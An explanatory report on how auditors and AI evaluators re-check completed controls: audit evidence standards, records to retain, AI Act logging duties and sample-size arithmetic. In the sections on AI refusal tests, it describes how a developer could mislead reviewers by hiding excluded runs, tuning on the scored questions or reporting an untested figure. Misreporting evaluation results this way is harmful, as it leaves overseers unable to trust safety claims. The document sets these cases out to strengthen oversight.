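# Re-checking completed controls: can audit evidence be reproduced later?

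## What does it mean to reproduce the evidence for a completed control?

A control is a step an organisation takes to prevent or detect a failure. For example, companies require a second signature on large payments, compare their ledgers with their bank statements, close the computer accounts of employees who leave and, if they build AI models, test a model for dangerous behaviour before releasing it. A completed control is a single occasion on which someone carries out a control and records it as done. If 300 employees leave a company in a year, it should have 300 completed account closures, which form the population a reviewer can sample. Evidence means the records, such as tickets, log entries, signed forms and test output, offered to show that someone carried out the control and that it gave the stated result.

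The people who later rely on a control usually did not see it performed. A regulator, a customer or the company's own board sees a spreadsheet with 300 rows marked "done" and wants to know whether an independent person would reach the same entries from the evidence. Financial auditors have long dealt with this problem, and much of the vocabulary comes from them. In the United States, auditors of listed companies follow the standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The PCAOB's *AS 1105* defines audit evidence as all the information an auditor uses in reaching a conclusion, including information that contradicts what management asserts, so a folder of favourable records chosen by the people who ran the control falls well short.

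Many countries outside the United States follow the standards of the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which is rewriting its standard on evidence. The board released the draft, *Proposed International Standard on Auditing 500 (Revised)* (2026), in August (IAASB, 2026), and comments close on December 15. The IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) schedules the final text for the last quarter of 2027, so the existing definitions will hold for some time.

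### Four ways to test a control

The PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the US standard on auditing internal control, distinguishes between a control's design effectiveness and its operating effectiveness. A control's design is effective if the control would prevent or catch the failure when people follow it. Its operation is effective if people with the right authority and skill did follow it. Re-checking completed controls is mostly about operation, although a run of failures often indicates a problem with the design.

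Auditors have four procedures for testing a control's operation. Inquiry is asking people who know, such as asking the IT manager how quickly departing employees' accounts are closed. Observation is watching someone carry out the control, such as an administrator closing an account. Inspection is examining records or other documents, such as the ticket for the closure. Reperformance is carrying out the control again, independently of the staff who did it first. In this example, the auditor uses the leaving time and the log entry to work out whether the administrator met the deadline. The PCAOB ranks the four in that order, from least evidence to most, and says that inquiry alone is not enough to conclude that a control is effective. The exception is that inquiry may be enough to cover the remaining months of the year if the auditor has already tested the control that year and sees little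 risk that it has since stopped working.

The international standards have the same rule, in both the UK text (the Financial Reporting Council's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 330 (Revised July 2017)* (2022)) and New Zealand's (the External Reporting Board's *International Standard on Auditing (New Zealand) 500, Audit Evidence* (2026)). None of them argues for it at length, but the reasons follow from their general principles on reliability. Evidence is stronger when it comes from outside the organisation, when the auditor obtains it directly, and when someone wrote it down at the time. An answer from the person who ran the control has none of these strengths. It also tends to describe the usual practice rather than the particular case. Someone may sincerely say "we always do it the same day" and still be wrong about one employee in March. The External Reporting Board does allow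 that inquiry may turn up evidence of an error, so an admission that the control lapsed carries much more weight than an assurance that it did not.

Observation shows only how a control operates while the auditor is watching, and people may behave differently when an auditor is in the room. An auditor also can't observe a control that was completed eight months ago. That leaves inspection and reperformance. Inspection can be shallow, because a signature on a review form proves that someone signed it but is weak evidence that they reviewed anything.

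### To retrace, to recompute, to re-run

The standards' definition of reperformance covers an auditor who redoes last March's reconciliation from the ledger and bank statement, and also one who puts the same test questions to an AI model a second time. The reconciliation needs only the stored documents, but the AI test needs the model to still be available and to behave as it did before.

Scientists make the same distinction. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) uses "reproducibility" for getting consistent results from the same data and code, and "replicability" for getting consistent results from newly gathered data. It also acknowledges that some fields treat the two words as synonyms and others reverse their meanings. To avoid this confusion, this section uses plainer verbs. Retracing a recorded result means following it back to the original records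 it rests on. Recomputing it means deriving it again from retained original records, without repeating the activity that produced them. Re-running means carrying out the activity again and comparing the new result with the old. A mismatch is a case where a re-check cannot reach the recorded result.

The first example is a departing employee. The Massachusetts Comptroller's *Revocation of security access required within 24 hours of major employment change* requires state departments to remove all of a person's access within 24 hours of a retirement, transfer, termination or suspension, and to log each deactivation and keep documentation of it. Suppose an employee leaves at 17:00 on a Monday, and the register shows that access was removed on time. Retracing means following that entry back to the system log, which shows that the account was disabled at 11:00 on Tuesday, and to the personnel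 file, which confirms that the employee left on Monday. Recomputing means subtracting the departure time from the time the account was disabled, which gives 18 hours and is within the limit.

Even when the check is a simple subtraction, the reviewer needs to know which limit applied. Massachusetts also had an IT security standard with a limit of "24 business hours", which the state auditor read as three business days. *PS-4 Personnel Termination*, the rule at Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi (TAMU-CC), sets a limit of 72 hours. If the administrator had closed the account at 11:00 on Thursday, 66 hours after the departure, the closure would have missed the Comptroller's limit but met the other two. A reviewer who recomputes against the wrong version of the rule will report false mismatches or miss real ones.

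Recomputing also assumes that its inputs are correct, so retracing them to their source matters more than it may seem to. The Virginia Auditor of Public Accounts' *Virginia Alcoholic Beverage Control Authority Report on Audit* (2025) examined 25 employees who had left the agency that runs Virginia's liquor stores. Six had kept their system access seven to 26 days too long. For four of the 25, the leaving date in the human resources (HR) system was wrong by 30 to 50 days when compared with the personnel files. Suppose such an error made someone who left on March 1 appear to have left on April 10, and the account was closed on April 5. However careful the arithmetic, a recomputation from the HR system would show that access was removed five days early, when the personnel file would show that it was removed 35 days late.

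Sometimes the data needed to recompute the evidence does not exist. The Intercept (2022) reports that inspectors at the US Department of Homeland Security found it "impossible" to determine whether officials had revoked former staff's access cards promptly or at all, because the software did not track this. *16.7*, a control description from the Center for Internet Security, recommends disabling old accounts instead of deleting them because deletion can also remove the audit trail.

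Nobody can re-run the case, because the employee left only once. An administrator could create a dummy account and close it today, but that would be a new event, and it would show only that the mechanism for closing accounts works today. For a control of this kind, the most a reviewer can do is recompute, so the review depends on the quality of the records and the rules on what to keep.

Suppose an AI developer will release a model only if it refuses at least 95% of 200 requests for help with dangerous activities, and the release form for one model records 194 refusals, or 97%. The developer should have stored transcripts of the evaluation run that show the prompts, the model's outputs and any calls it made to outside tools. A reviewer can retrace the figure from the release form to the results file to the transcripts, and might find that 20 of the 200 transcripts are missing, or that the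 model tested was an earlier version than the one released.

Recomputing means scoring the stored answers again without asking the model for new ones. Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), has a command for this. According to the UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow*, a user can apply the original scoring rule or a different one to a saved run, and the command keeps the old scores alongside the new ones by default. Many evaluations use a second AI model as the grader, and re-scoring calls that grader again. Recomputing then includes a small re-run that is easy to miss, and the count may shift from 194 to 192 even if no one made a mistake. As a security precaution, the UK AISI's *inspect score* warns users to re-score only logs they trust, because the command runs code named in the log and uses the model settings recorded there. Reviewers have a further reason for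 caution, because re-scoring with the developer's own code tests whether the code gives the same answer twice, but not whether the code is correct.

How far back a recomputation can go depends on which records the developer kept. *Regimes* (2026), a paper on improving AI systems through repeated testing, publishes the outcome of each question, so an outsider can recompute every reported statistic. Regenerating the outcomes requires the stored model responses, which are available only on request. Only totals survive from two earlier runs, so nobody can work out which questions went wrong. The package published with *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* (2026), a study of a multi-stage language-model system, deliberately omits the raw prompts and responses. An outsider can recompute its tables but cannot check whether each answer deserved its score. A claim to have recomputed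 a result is therefore incomplete unless the reader knows which records were used.

To re-run the evaluation, the reviewer sends the 200 requests to the model again. This is often possible, and it can expose problems the other checks miss, such as invented transcripts that add up correctly or a pass that was partly luck. However, *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* cautions that the same model name may give different outputs later if the company hosting the model has changed it. AI outputs also vary at random, so 191 refusals on the second attempt would not by itself discredit the first. A matching result also doesn't prove that the original test took place. A developer who skipped the test and guessed 97%, for a model that does refuse about 97% of the time, would pass a re-run, but a reviewer who tried to retrace the result would find no transcripts.

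Re-running therefore does not make the other two checks unnecessary. In *ReproBridge* (2026), for example, AI agents repeat experiments from machine-learning papers, and a matching number counts as a success only if a separate AI auditor does not then invalidate it. The assessment draws on the executed code as well as the figures. *Hearsay* (2026), a study of the logs that AI agents leave behind, extends retracing beyond the researchers' own files. The researchers obtained the model provider's stored copies of 708 model calls and released them with their own copies and a script that compares the two byte by byte. Matching copies from the provider are better evidence than any log that only the tested party holds.

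The fullest combination of checks comes from software testing. In *A Reproducibility Protocol for Cross-Implementation Evaluation of Post-Quantum ACVP Test Vectors* (2026), which concerns tests of cryptographic programs, a reviewer first confirms that every input came from a named public source and matches its digital fingerprint. The reviewer then runs the tests again, saving the results in a new folder so the originals stay untouched. They recalculate the totals from the raw records rather than relying on the summary file, and compare the new outcomes with the old ones, ignoring timestamps. The protocol classes a wrong fingerprint as an input problem and a wrong cryptographic key as a failed test. Reviewers of other controls would benefit from making similar distinctions, because a result recorded only as "mismatch" could mean that a record was missing, a sum was wrong or the system behaved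 differently the second time.

### Past cases, present working and monitoring

Re-checking a completed control is about what happened in the past, which is a separate question from whether the control works now. The Massachusetts Office of the State Auditor's *The Department of Transitional Assistance (DTA) Did Not Revoke Terminated Employees’ Access*, published in January 2020, treats the two questions separately. At the department, which administers welfare benefits, four of 25 sampled former employees had kept active accounts for six to 23 days after their termination dates. The department replied that it had since introduced weekly notifications and quarterly reviews, and that the latest review had found no late removals. The auditor answered that it had not examined that review and so could not conclude on the new controls. The four removals were late regardless of the new controls,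 and they are not evidence of whether those controls worked.

Which question matters depends on what the reader wants to rely on. The Financial Reporting Council requires auditors to test a control for the particular time, or throughout the period, for which they intend to rely on it. Under the PCAOB standard, a US auditor giving an opinion on controls as of the year-end may leave a replaced control untested if the new control meets the same objectives and has run long enough to be tested. Confusing the questions is a practical risk for AI. A reviewer who re-runs last year's evaluation on whatever model now has the same name has tested today's model, but may believe they have checked last year's result.

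Continuous monitoring is different, in that software checks live systems at frequent intervals, usually on behalf of the organisation itself. The compliance company Drata sells one such check, and its *Test 95* describes how the software inspects company records to determine whether former employees' accounts are gone. Monitoring can cover every case instead of a sample, and the PCAOB accepts examination of a whole population where an auditor can automate the procedure effectively. But a monitor that reads the HR system repeats that system's errors, and would have passed a case like the April 10 one above. A monitor that finds on Friday that an account is closed also cannot determine whether it closed on Monday or Thursday unless someone recorded the time. Monitoring is best treated as another control, with its own completed occasions and evidence, which a reviewer can sample like any other.

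### Who does the re-checking

Internal auditors do much of this work. They are employed by the organisation but are independent of the staff who run its controls. In IIA-Australia's *Reperformance in the Assurance Process* (2023), they reperform controls directly and also repeat parts of the checks that managers and compliance teams have already made. External auditors give an opinion that others rely on. They may use internal auditors' work, within limits. The PCAOB rules out work by people with little objectivity, however competent they are, and expects external auditors to do more of the testing themselves as the risk associated with a control rises. In government, state auditors and inspectors general serve as the external auditors, and they still regularly report problems with the leaver control. Jamison (2026), in *DHS OIG Finds Deficiencies in CBP’s IT Access Control*, reports that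 20% of the employee accounts sampled at US Customs and Border Protection had stayed open too long after their owners left.

Regulators also inspect auditors' work. The Financial Reporting Council monitors and enforces audit quality in the UK, and the PCAOB inspects audit firms in the United States. They sample completed audits and use the auditor's own file as evidence. If an auditor recomputed 25 leaving times but didn't record which log entries they used, the inspector has little more than the auditor's word to rely on.

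## What records must be kept so that a stranger can repeat the check?

Auditors write their files for readers who did not see the testing, such as next year's team, a successor firm or a government inspector. The staff who did the testing may have left by the time someone opens the file, so standard-setters have had to decide how much a stranger needs to know.

The PCAOB's *AS 1215*, the US standard on audit documentation, requires a file to contain enough for an "experienced auditor, having no previous connection with the engagement" to understand the procedures the audit team carried out, the evidence it obtained and the conclusions it reached. That auditor must also be able to tell who did the work, who reviewed it and when. The Financial Reporting Council's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 230* (2025), the UK edition of the equivalent international standard, ISA 230, sets almost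 the same test, but adds that the auditor must be able to understand the significant judgments behind the conclusions.

The PCAOB took the idea from government auditing. According to the 2004 appendix to the PCAOB's *AS 1215*, auditors at the US General Accounting Office had long reviewed audits they had not worked on, and the PCAOB's own inspectors would now do the same. During the consultation, some commenters argued that only a partner with many years of experience could follow a whole audit file. The board instead chose as its standard a reader with a reasonable understanding of auditing who has studied the company's industry. Auditors therefore have to write more, because a less expert reader needs more explained.

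### Understanding the work or repeating it

Internal auditors have a stricter rule than those of the PCAOB and the Financial Reporting Council, which ask only that the reader understand the work. The *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), their international professional body, require the file to allow an informed and competent person to "repeat the work and derive the same engagement results".

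Suppose an auditor checking a control over departing employees writes, "Selected 25 leavers from the HR list, compared leaving times with the system log, no late closures." An experienced stranger can understand this note but can't repeat the check, because the note doesn't identify the 25 people, the log or the time limit.

Both external standards partly close this gap by requiring auditors to identify the items they tested. For a sample of payments, the PCAOB suggests listing the check numbers. If the auditor picked items at regular intervals, the record only needs the source, the starting point and the interval, for example every 40th invoice in the October-to-December sales journal, starting with number 452. But if someone later adds a missing invoice to the journal or removes a duplicate, counting every 40th entry leads to different invoices. Writing down 25 employee numbers takes a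 few minutes and avoids this problem.

Even when the file identifies every item, it need not contain a copy of what the auditor looked at. The PCAOB asks for copies or abstracts of significant contracts and agreements, but not of every record inspected. The Financial Reporting Council allows auditors to copy a company's records into the file, but warns that the file is no substitute for the company's records. A log entry showing that an administrator disabled an account at 11:00 on Tuesday may therefore exist only on the company's system. If the company deletes its logs after 12 months, a reviewer in the third year may be unable to repeat the check, even if the file fully describes what the auditor did.

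Such a file would pass the test of understanding, but whether it would pass the IIA's test depends on how strictly one reads that test. On a strict reading, the internal auditor should have kept a copy of the log, because nobody can derive the same result from a log that no longer exists. However, the IIA lists the "source(s) of data", rather than the data, among the things a file should contain, so an internal auditor could argue that naming the source was enough. The strict reading is the useful one for anyone who wants to re-check completed controls later.

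Under both external standards, an auditor's spoken explanation may clarify a written record but can't replace it. The PCAOB originally wanted to adapt a Californian rule under which missing documentation creates a presumption that the auditor did not do the work. It dropped the presumption after commenters objected that courts might apply it in lawsuits, but kept the requirement that an auditor with a gap in the file produce "persuasive other evidence". The PCAOB also said that a completed and initialled checklist should generally not be the only record that someone performed a procedure. A spreadsheet with 300 rows marked "done" is essentially the same kind of record as that checklist.

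### How long auditors keep the file

US auditors must keep the file for at least seven years from the date they allow the company to use their report, a minimum Congress set in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. They must assemble the final version of the file within 14 days of that date, down from 45 days before the change described in a Federal Register notice (2024). The 14-day limit applied first to the largest firms, those that reported on more than 100 listed companies in 2024. For all other firms, it covers financial years beginning on or after December 15, 2025, so a small firm whose clients use the calendar year will first have to meet it in early 2027. The current text of the PCAOB's *AS 1215* lists further amendments that take effect on December 15, 2026, but they don't change either period.

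ISA 230 is looser. Auditors ordinarily have up to 60 days after the date of their report to complete the file, and ordinarily keep it for at least five years. In the UK, the Financial Reporting Council has made the 60 days a fixed limit.

Once the file is complete, auditors may not delete anything from it. They may add material if they record who added it, when and why. Until the file is complete, they may still discard superseded drafts, so a shorter deadline for completing it leaves less time for the file to change after the report is out.

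The IIA sets no retention period, leaving this to the law and each organisation's policies. An internal auditor could therefore prepare a file that meets the strictest of these tests and, if no law prevents it, destroy it a year later under company policy. The IIA's standards also have less force than those of the PCAOB and the Financial Reporting Council, which bind external auditors. An internal audit team that departs from the IIA's standards must disclose this and explain why in its final report on the work.

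### What AI rules require

The European Union's AI Act makes record-keeping for AI a legal requirement, but most of the detailed duties have not yet taken effect. The Act classes some systems as "high-risk", such as those that employers use in recruitment or banks use to judge creditworthiness. Article 12, as adopted in 2024, requires these systems to log events automatically while they operate. Article 19 requires their providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and Article 18 requires them to keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market.

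In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the high-risk duties will now apply from December 2, 2027 to uses such as recruitment and credit, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. Its summary of the main changes lists no change to the retention periods. A system that reaches the market before the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. Some recruitment tools may therefore run for years with no legal requirement to keep their logs.

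The six-month minimum is short for a later re-check. A reviewer who samples last year's decisions in January could find that the provider had lawfully deleted the log of a decision made in March. The logs also cover the system in use, so they would help a reviewer retrace how it ranked an applicant on a particular day, but they do not include transcripts of the tests the developer ran before release.

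The AI developer from the previous section, which tests whether its model refuses dangerous requests, would more likely come under the Act's rules for general-purpose models. These rules have applied since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers for breaking them since August 2, 2026. They require technical documentation, but the requirement for repeatability comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that developers can sign as a way to show that they comply with the Act. Appendix 3 of its Safety and Security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate reproducibility, internal validity (the result reflects the model and not a flaw in the test) and external validity (the result holds outside the test).

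The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a voluntary document on the same subject, NIST AI 800-2, as an initial public draft on January 30, 2026. It covers automated tests of language models. The accompanying notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, invited comments until March 31 and described consistent practices for reproducible AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge". An international network of government AI institutes still linked to the draft in guidance it published in July.

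That guidance, *Best Practice* from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, has the most practical list of records. The network's members are the European Union and nine countries, including the United States, the UK, Japan and Kenya. Its guidance is non-binding and aimed at outside evaluators rather than developers. The network asks evaluators to keep full logs of what the model received, what it produced and how it interacted with its surroundings. If a second AI model does the grading, they should keep its logs too. They should also record the version of the model being tested, the company that served it, the exact version of the test code and all relevant settings. The network warns that without these details, the logs may be impossible to interpret or reproduce later.

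The guidance mainly covers tests of what models can do, so tests of whether a model refuses dangerous requests are strictly outside its scope. The network also excludes tests of AI agents, though it notes that many of the same practices apply to them. The list of records still applies to refusal tests with little change, because a reviewer has to retrace and recompute the score in the same way.

### A record for each example

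For a departing employee, the record can be short. The table fills it in for the Monday departure from the previous section.

| Field | Example entry | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Case | Employee 4471, from the list of 300 leavers exported on January 8 | The reviewer cannot find the case or check that the list was complete |
| Rule | 24-hour limit, with a copy of the version then in force | The reviewer may apply a 72-hour limit, or a limit in business hours |
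| Departure | Monday 17:00, copied from the personnel file | A wrong date in the HR system goes unnoticed |
| Access held | Email, payroll system and building card | One closed account hides another that is still open |
| Closure | Tuesday 11:00 for each item, with the log entries and their time zone | The reviewer has only the word "done", or miscounts the hours |
| Result | 18 hours, within the limit | The reviewer has nothing to compare with the new calculation |
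| People | Who closed the accounts, who checked the closure, and the dates | Nobody can follow up a discrepancy |

The records must include the time zone of each timestamp, because many systems log events in universal time while HR staff write down local time. In Boston in winter the two differ by five hours, so a closure after 22 hours can appear to breach a 24-hour limit.

An AI test needs a longer record because more things can affect the result. The example is again the refusal test, with 194 refusals out of 200.

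| Field | What to keep | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact identifier, the company that served the model, the date and any known serving details | The reviewer tests a different model with the same name |
| Prompts | All 200 requests in full, with any standing instructions and templates around them | A small change in wording changes the refusals |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, other randomness settings, reasoning effort and attempts per request | The reviewer re-runs the test under different conditions |
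| Safeguards | Whether filters around the model were on or off | Nobody can tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked the request |
| Tools | Each tool the model could call, its version and any internet access | The model has more or less help the second time |
| Environment | Software versions, and the files and systems the model could reach | Errors in the setup look like behaviour of the model |
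| Scoring code | The exact code version, the marking instructions, and the grader's version and logs | The reviewer cannot recompute the 194 |
| Raw transcripts | Every prompt, output, tool call and error message | The reviewer can neither retrace nor recompute the result |
| Excluded runs | Every other run, its purpose and the reason for leaving it out | A lucky result looks like a typical one |
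| Result | 194 of 200, the 95% threshold and the date someone set it | The developer could have moved the threshold afterwards |

Temperature controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. Setting it to zero removes most of the randomness, but outputs can still vary with how the company serving the model batches requests. Reasoning effort is the amount of working a model does before it answers. The serving company matters because companies can run the same model differently. Some accept longer inputs than others, and some store the model's internal numbers at lower precision to save money, which can change the answers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore asks evaluators to record both the model's name and who served it.

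Excluded runs are probably the easiest field to leave out, and omitting them can do a lot of damage. Suppose a model's true refusal rate is 94%, just below the threshold, and the outcomes of the 200 requests are independent. The model has about a 34% chance of passing any one run by refusing at least 190 requests. If the developer runs the whole test five times and reports only the best result, the chance of a pass rises to about 88%. All 200 transcripts from the passing run would be genuine, and a reviewer who retraced and recomputed the score would find nothing wrong without a record of the other four runs.

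Financial auditing offers little guidance on keeping records of earlier test runs. Auditors must keep information that contradicts their final conclusion on a significant matter, but the Financial Reporting Council lets them throw away superseded drafts and notes of preliminary thinking. This makes sense for a reconciliation, where a corrected sum replaces a wrong one, but an earlier AI test run is a separate measurement of the same model and may be just as valid as the one the developer reported. The network asks evaluators to record which settings they tried, which they discarded and why they chose the final ones, and to label each log as a debugging run, a development run or a final test.

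The list of prompts should also show how the developer used each one. Evaluators often adjust a test's wording or settings before the final run. The network says that making these adjustments on the questions used for the final score is one of the most common and consequential mistakes. As a starting point, it suggests using 70% to 80% of the questions for adjustments and holding back 20% to 30% for the reported result. Suppose a developer rewrote the model's standing instructions until it refused 194 of these 200 requests. The figure would be weak evidence of how the model handles the next 200, and a reviewer would need the development records to discover the rewriting.

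### Cost, personal data and leaked questions

Complaints about the burden of documentation predate AI. In the PCAOB's 2003 consultation, commenters argued that a strict rule would make auditors write down every conversation and passing thought, adding volume without improving quality. The PCAOB replied that auditors had to document procedures and final conclusions but not each conversation or interim view. The Financial Reporting Council likewise accepts that documenting every matter an auditor considers is neither necessary nor practicable. The EU's Digital Omnibus also simplifies documentation duties for smaller companies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*.

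For AI tests, storage is rarely the main expense. If each of the 200 transcripts takes up 10 kilobytes, the full set takes up two megabytes, less than a typical phone photograph. Long agent runs take up far more space, and staff need time to label runs and document choices. The network acknowledges that outside evaluators may not be able to afford everything on its list and leaves open what they should prioritise. They could sensibly start with the records nobody can recreate later, which are the transcripts, the model version, the settings and the list of runs. Staff can write a clearer description of the method afterwards, although the Financial Reporting Council warns that records made after the work are likely to be less accurate.

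Personal data is a stronger objection for the departing employee than for the AI test. A personnel file may show why someone left, which a reviewer doesn't need to know. Most of the problem is solved if the record contains an employee number, the two times and the relevant log entries, while HR keeps the list matching numbers to names. The Financial Reporting Council already suggests identifying purchase orders by date and unique number, and the same approach works for people. A reviewer who wants to confirm the leaving date still has to see the relevant page of the personnel file, but can do so on the organisation's premises without taking a copy.

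AI transcripts contain personal data mainly when testers take prompts from real users' conversations. Redacting names protects those users but changes the text that the grader scored, so recomputing the count from the redacted version could give a different result. An evaluator can avoid this by keeping the original under restricted access and releasing a redacted copy for general reading.

The objection about leaked questions is strongest for AI. Developers train models on very large amounts of text, and if the test questions end up in it, later models may score well because they were trained on those questions. The network recommends keeping questions or answers private to reduce this risk. In the transcripts of a test about dangerous activities, the six answers in which the model did not refuse may also contain instructions that nobody should publish.

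Evaluators can meet both concerns by keeping the complete record in sealed storage, meaning an encrypted copy that only named reviewers can open, with a digital fingerprint stored elsewhere so that any change can be detected. Financial auditing has always worked in roughly this way. Inspectors, successor auditors and advisers to the company's audit committee may read audit files, but the public may not, so the "stranger" in the auditing standards does not mean just any member of the public.

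Sealed storage protects the questions during retracing, and during recomputation if the scoring code runs on the reviewer's own machine. It protects them less during a re-run, because the reviewer has to send all 200 requests to the model again. If an outside company serves the model, that company receives the questions a second time, and companies differ in how long they keep such data. This is a good reason to retrace and recompute first, and to re-run only if doubt remains.

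When access to the transcripts is controlled, readers who can't see them have to rely on the people who can, so they also need to know who those people are, what they were allowed to examine and who paid them. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard form for this information, covering who the evaluators are, the scope and method of the evaluation, the evaluators' access and resources, the integrity of the process, and any independent review. Developers or evaluators can redact confidential details and describe evaluators' backgrounds in anonymous, aggregated form.

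The researchers also scored 20 reports on advanced AI systems from 2023 to early 2025, giving each item zero for no information, one for minimal information and two for a full account. The reports did reasonably well on what the evaluators tested, averaging 1.25. They averaged 0.35 on access and resources, where 13 gave no information and none gave a full account. They averaged 0.15 on integrity, which includes how the evaluators were chosen and paid. Seventeen gave no information on integrity, so most readers could not tell whether the evaluators had a reason to be lenient. The scores measure how fully the reports described the evaluations, not how well the evaluators carried them out.

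## How many completed controls must be sampled, and how are they chosen?

Rechecking all 300 departures takes time, so reviewers usually check a sample and draw a conclusion about the rest. The sample size depends mostly on two numbers, which reviewers should settle before they look at any case. The tolerable rate is the highest share of failing cases they are prepared to accept. The confidence level is the chance of finding a problem if the true failure rate is as high as the tolerable rate. A case fails if the account closed late or if the evidence does not lead to the recorded result.

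Missing evidence normally counts as a failure too, which prevents a team from improving its results by losing unfavourable records. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022), the Irish edition of the international standard on sampling, requires auditors to count a case as a deviation if they can't test it, for example because the documents are lost, and have no suitable alternative test. They may pick a replacement only if the test doesn't apply to the case, as with a properly voided check.

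### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a share p of all cases fail. A case picked at random passes with probability 1 − p. In a large population, removing one case hardly changes the mix, so the next case also passes with probability 1 − p, and the chance that all n cases pass is:

(1 − p)^n

If 5% of cases fail, ten random cases will all pass about 60% of the time, so a clean sample of ten means little. With 59 cases the chance falls to 4.8%. A reviewer who finds 59 clean cases can say that a control with a failure rate of 5% or more would produce such a sample less than one time in 20. This is what 95% confidence means here. To find the sample size for any other tolerable rate, the reviewer sets the expression equal to 0.05 and solves for n, rounding up:

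n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

Since ln(0.05) is about −3, a quick approximation for small rates is 3 divided by p.

A reviewer can also plan to accept one failure. The chance of seeing at most one failure is (1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n−1), so the reviewer needs a larger sample to bring it below 5%.

| Tolerable rate | No failures allowed, 90% confidence | No failures allowed, 95% confidence | One failure allowed, 95% confidence |
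|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 45 | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 473 |

The larger sample makes the reviewer less likely to reject a good control. If a control fails 1% of the time, 59 cases will include at least one failure about 45% of the time, and the reviewer will reject a control that is well within the 5% limit. With 93 cases and one failure allowed, this happens about 24% of the time. An early edition of *Audit Sampling*, the guide of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), also gives a sample size of 59 if the auditor expects no failures and 93 if the auditor expects about 1% of cases to fail.

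The reviewer has to decide beforehand how many failures to allow. Someone who plans for no failures in 59 cases, finds one and then decides that one is acceptable can rule out only failure rates above about 7.8%. The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the US standard on audit sampling, gives a similar example. With a tolerable rate of 5%, an auditor may accept a control after 60 clean cases, but may conclude that the risk is too high after two or more failures. Two failures in 60 is a rate of 3.3%, but if the true rate were exactly 5%, a sample of 60 would still contain two or fewer failures about 42% of the time.

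The same formula gives the highest failure rate still compatible with a clean sample at 95% confidence. For 25 account closures with no failures, that rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/25), or 11.3%. Among 300 leavers, as many as 32 closures could still have been late.

When a sample contains failures, the PCAOB treats the sample's failure rate as the best estimate for the population, but small samples leave a wide margin of error. For example, the four late removals among 25 at the Massachusetts welfare department are a rate of 16%. If the auditor picked the 25 at random from a large population, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 4.5% to 36%, so the auditor can conclude that there is a problem but not how big it is.

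These figures hold only if the reviewer recognises every failing case in the sample. If the reviewer overlooks one failure in five, a true failure rate of 5% looks like 4%, and the sample has to grow from 59 to 74. The PCAOB calls this nonsampling risk, and it remains even when an auditor examines every item. A reviewer who checks closing times against a wrong leaving date in the HR system will miss late closures whether the sample is 30 or 300.

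### Small populations

In a small population, each passing case that the reviewer removes leaves a noticeably higher share of failing ones behind. The exact chance of drawing no failures, when D of N cases fail, is the number of ways to choose n cases from the good ones divided by the number of ways to choose n from all of them:

C(N − D, n) / C(N, n)

If five of 50 cases fail, a sample of 22 has a 4.6% chance of missing all five, and a sample of 21 has a 5.6% chance. Keeping that chance below 5% therefore requires 22 cases, whereas the large-population formula would require 29.

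For the 300 leavers, the correction reduces the sample from 59 to 54 at a tolerable rate of 5%. At a tolerable rate of 1%, which is three late closures, it reduces the sample from 299 to 189.

The correction becomes negligible in large populations, where IAASA notes that population size has little if any effect on sample size. A random sample of 59 is as informative about ten million payments as about 10,000. Checking a fixed percentage is therefore a poor rule. A 10% sample of the 50 cases above would contain five cases and miss all five failures about 58% of the time. A 10% sample of 10,000 would contain 1,000, far more than a 5% tolerable rate requires.

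### What large audit firms do

*Audit sampling* (2023), by the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), compares the methods of seven large audit firms (PwC, Deloitte, KPMG, EY, Mazars, BDO and Grant Thornton) and lists their sample sizes for controls that run at different frequencies. The last column below adds the chance that a random sample of each size would miss a substantial problem.

| Frequency | Range across the firms | AICPA suggestion | Chance of drawing no failures |
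|---|---|---|---|
| Many times a day | 10 to 60 | Depends on the chosen rates | 35% to 0.2%, if 10% of occasions fail |
| Weekly | 4 to 11 | 5 to 9 | 66% to 29%, if five of 52 weeks fail |
| Monthly | 2 to 4 | 2 to 4 | 83% to 67%, if one month fails |
| Quarterly | 1 to 3 | 2 | 75% to 25%, if one quarter fails |

The firms use the extremes of 10 and 60 only in situations such as when a control carries little risk or when the team plans to test just one control. Two firms set the sample at 40 cases instead of 25 for tests that allow one failure. The two plans give almost identical assurance, since no failures in 25 and one in 40 both exclude failure rates above about 11.3%.

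The samples for weekly, monthly and quarterly controls give much less assurance than the 95% rule. Auditors can accept this because they usually also examine the transactions themselves and look for unexpected movements in the accounts. A reviewer with no other evidence has less justification for checking only two months out of 12, especially as checking all 12 would not take long.

*Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies* (Christensen, Elder and Glover, 2015) surveyed the sampling experts of six large international firms, five of which gave figures. Most of the five used a confidence level of 90% to 95%, though one went as low as 60%. Their tolerable rates ranged from 5% to 10%, and they usually planned for no failures. At 90% to 95% confidence, these choices imply samples of 22 to 59 cases. A firm that tests 25 cases has therefore typically accepted either a tolerable rate near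 10% or a confidence level below 95%. A client who is told only that the firm tested 25 cases and found no failures can't tell which of these it accepted.

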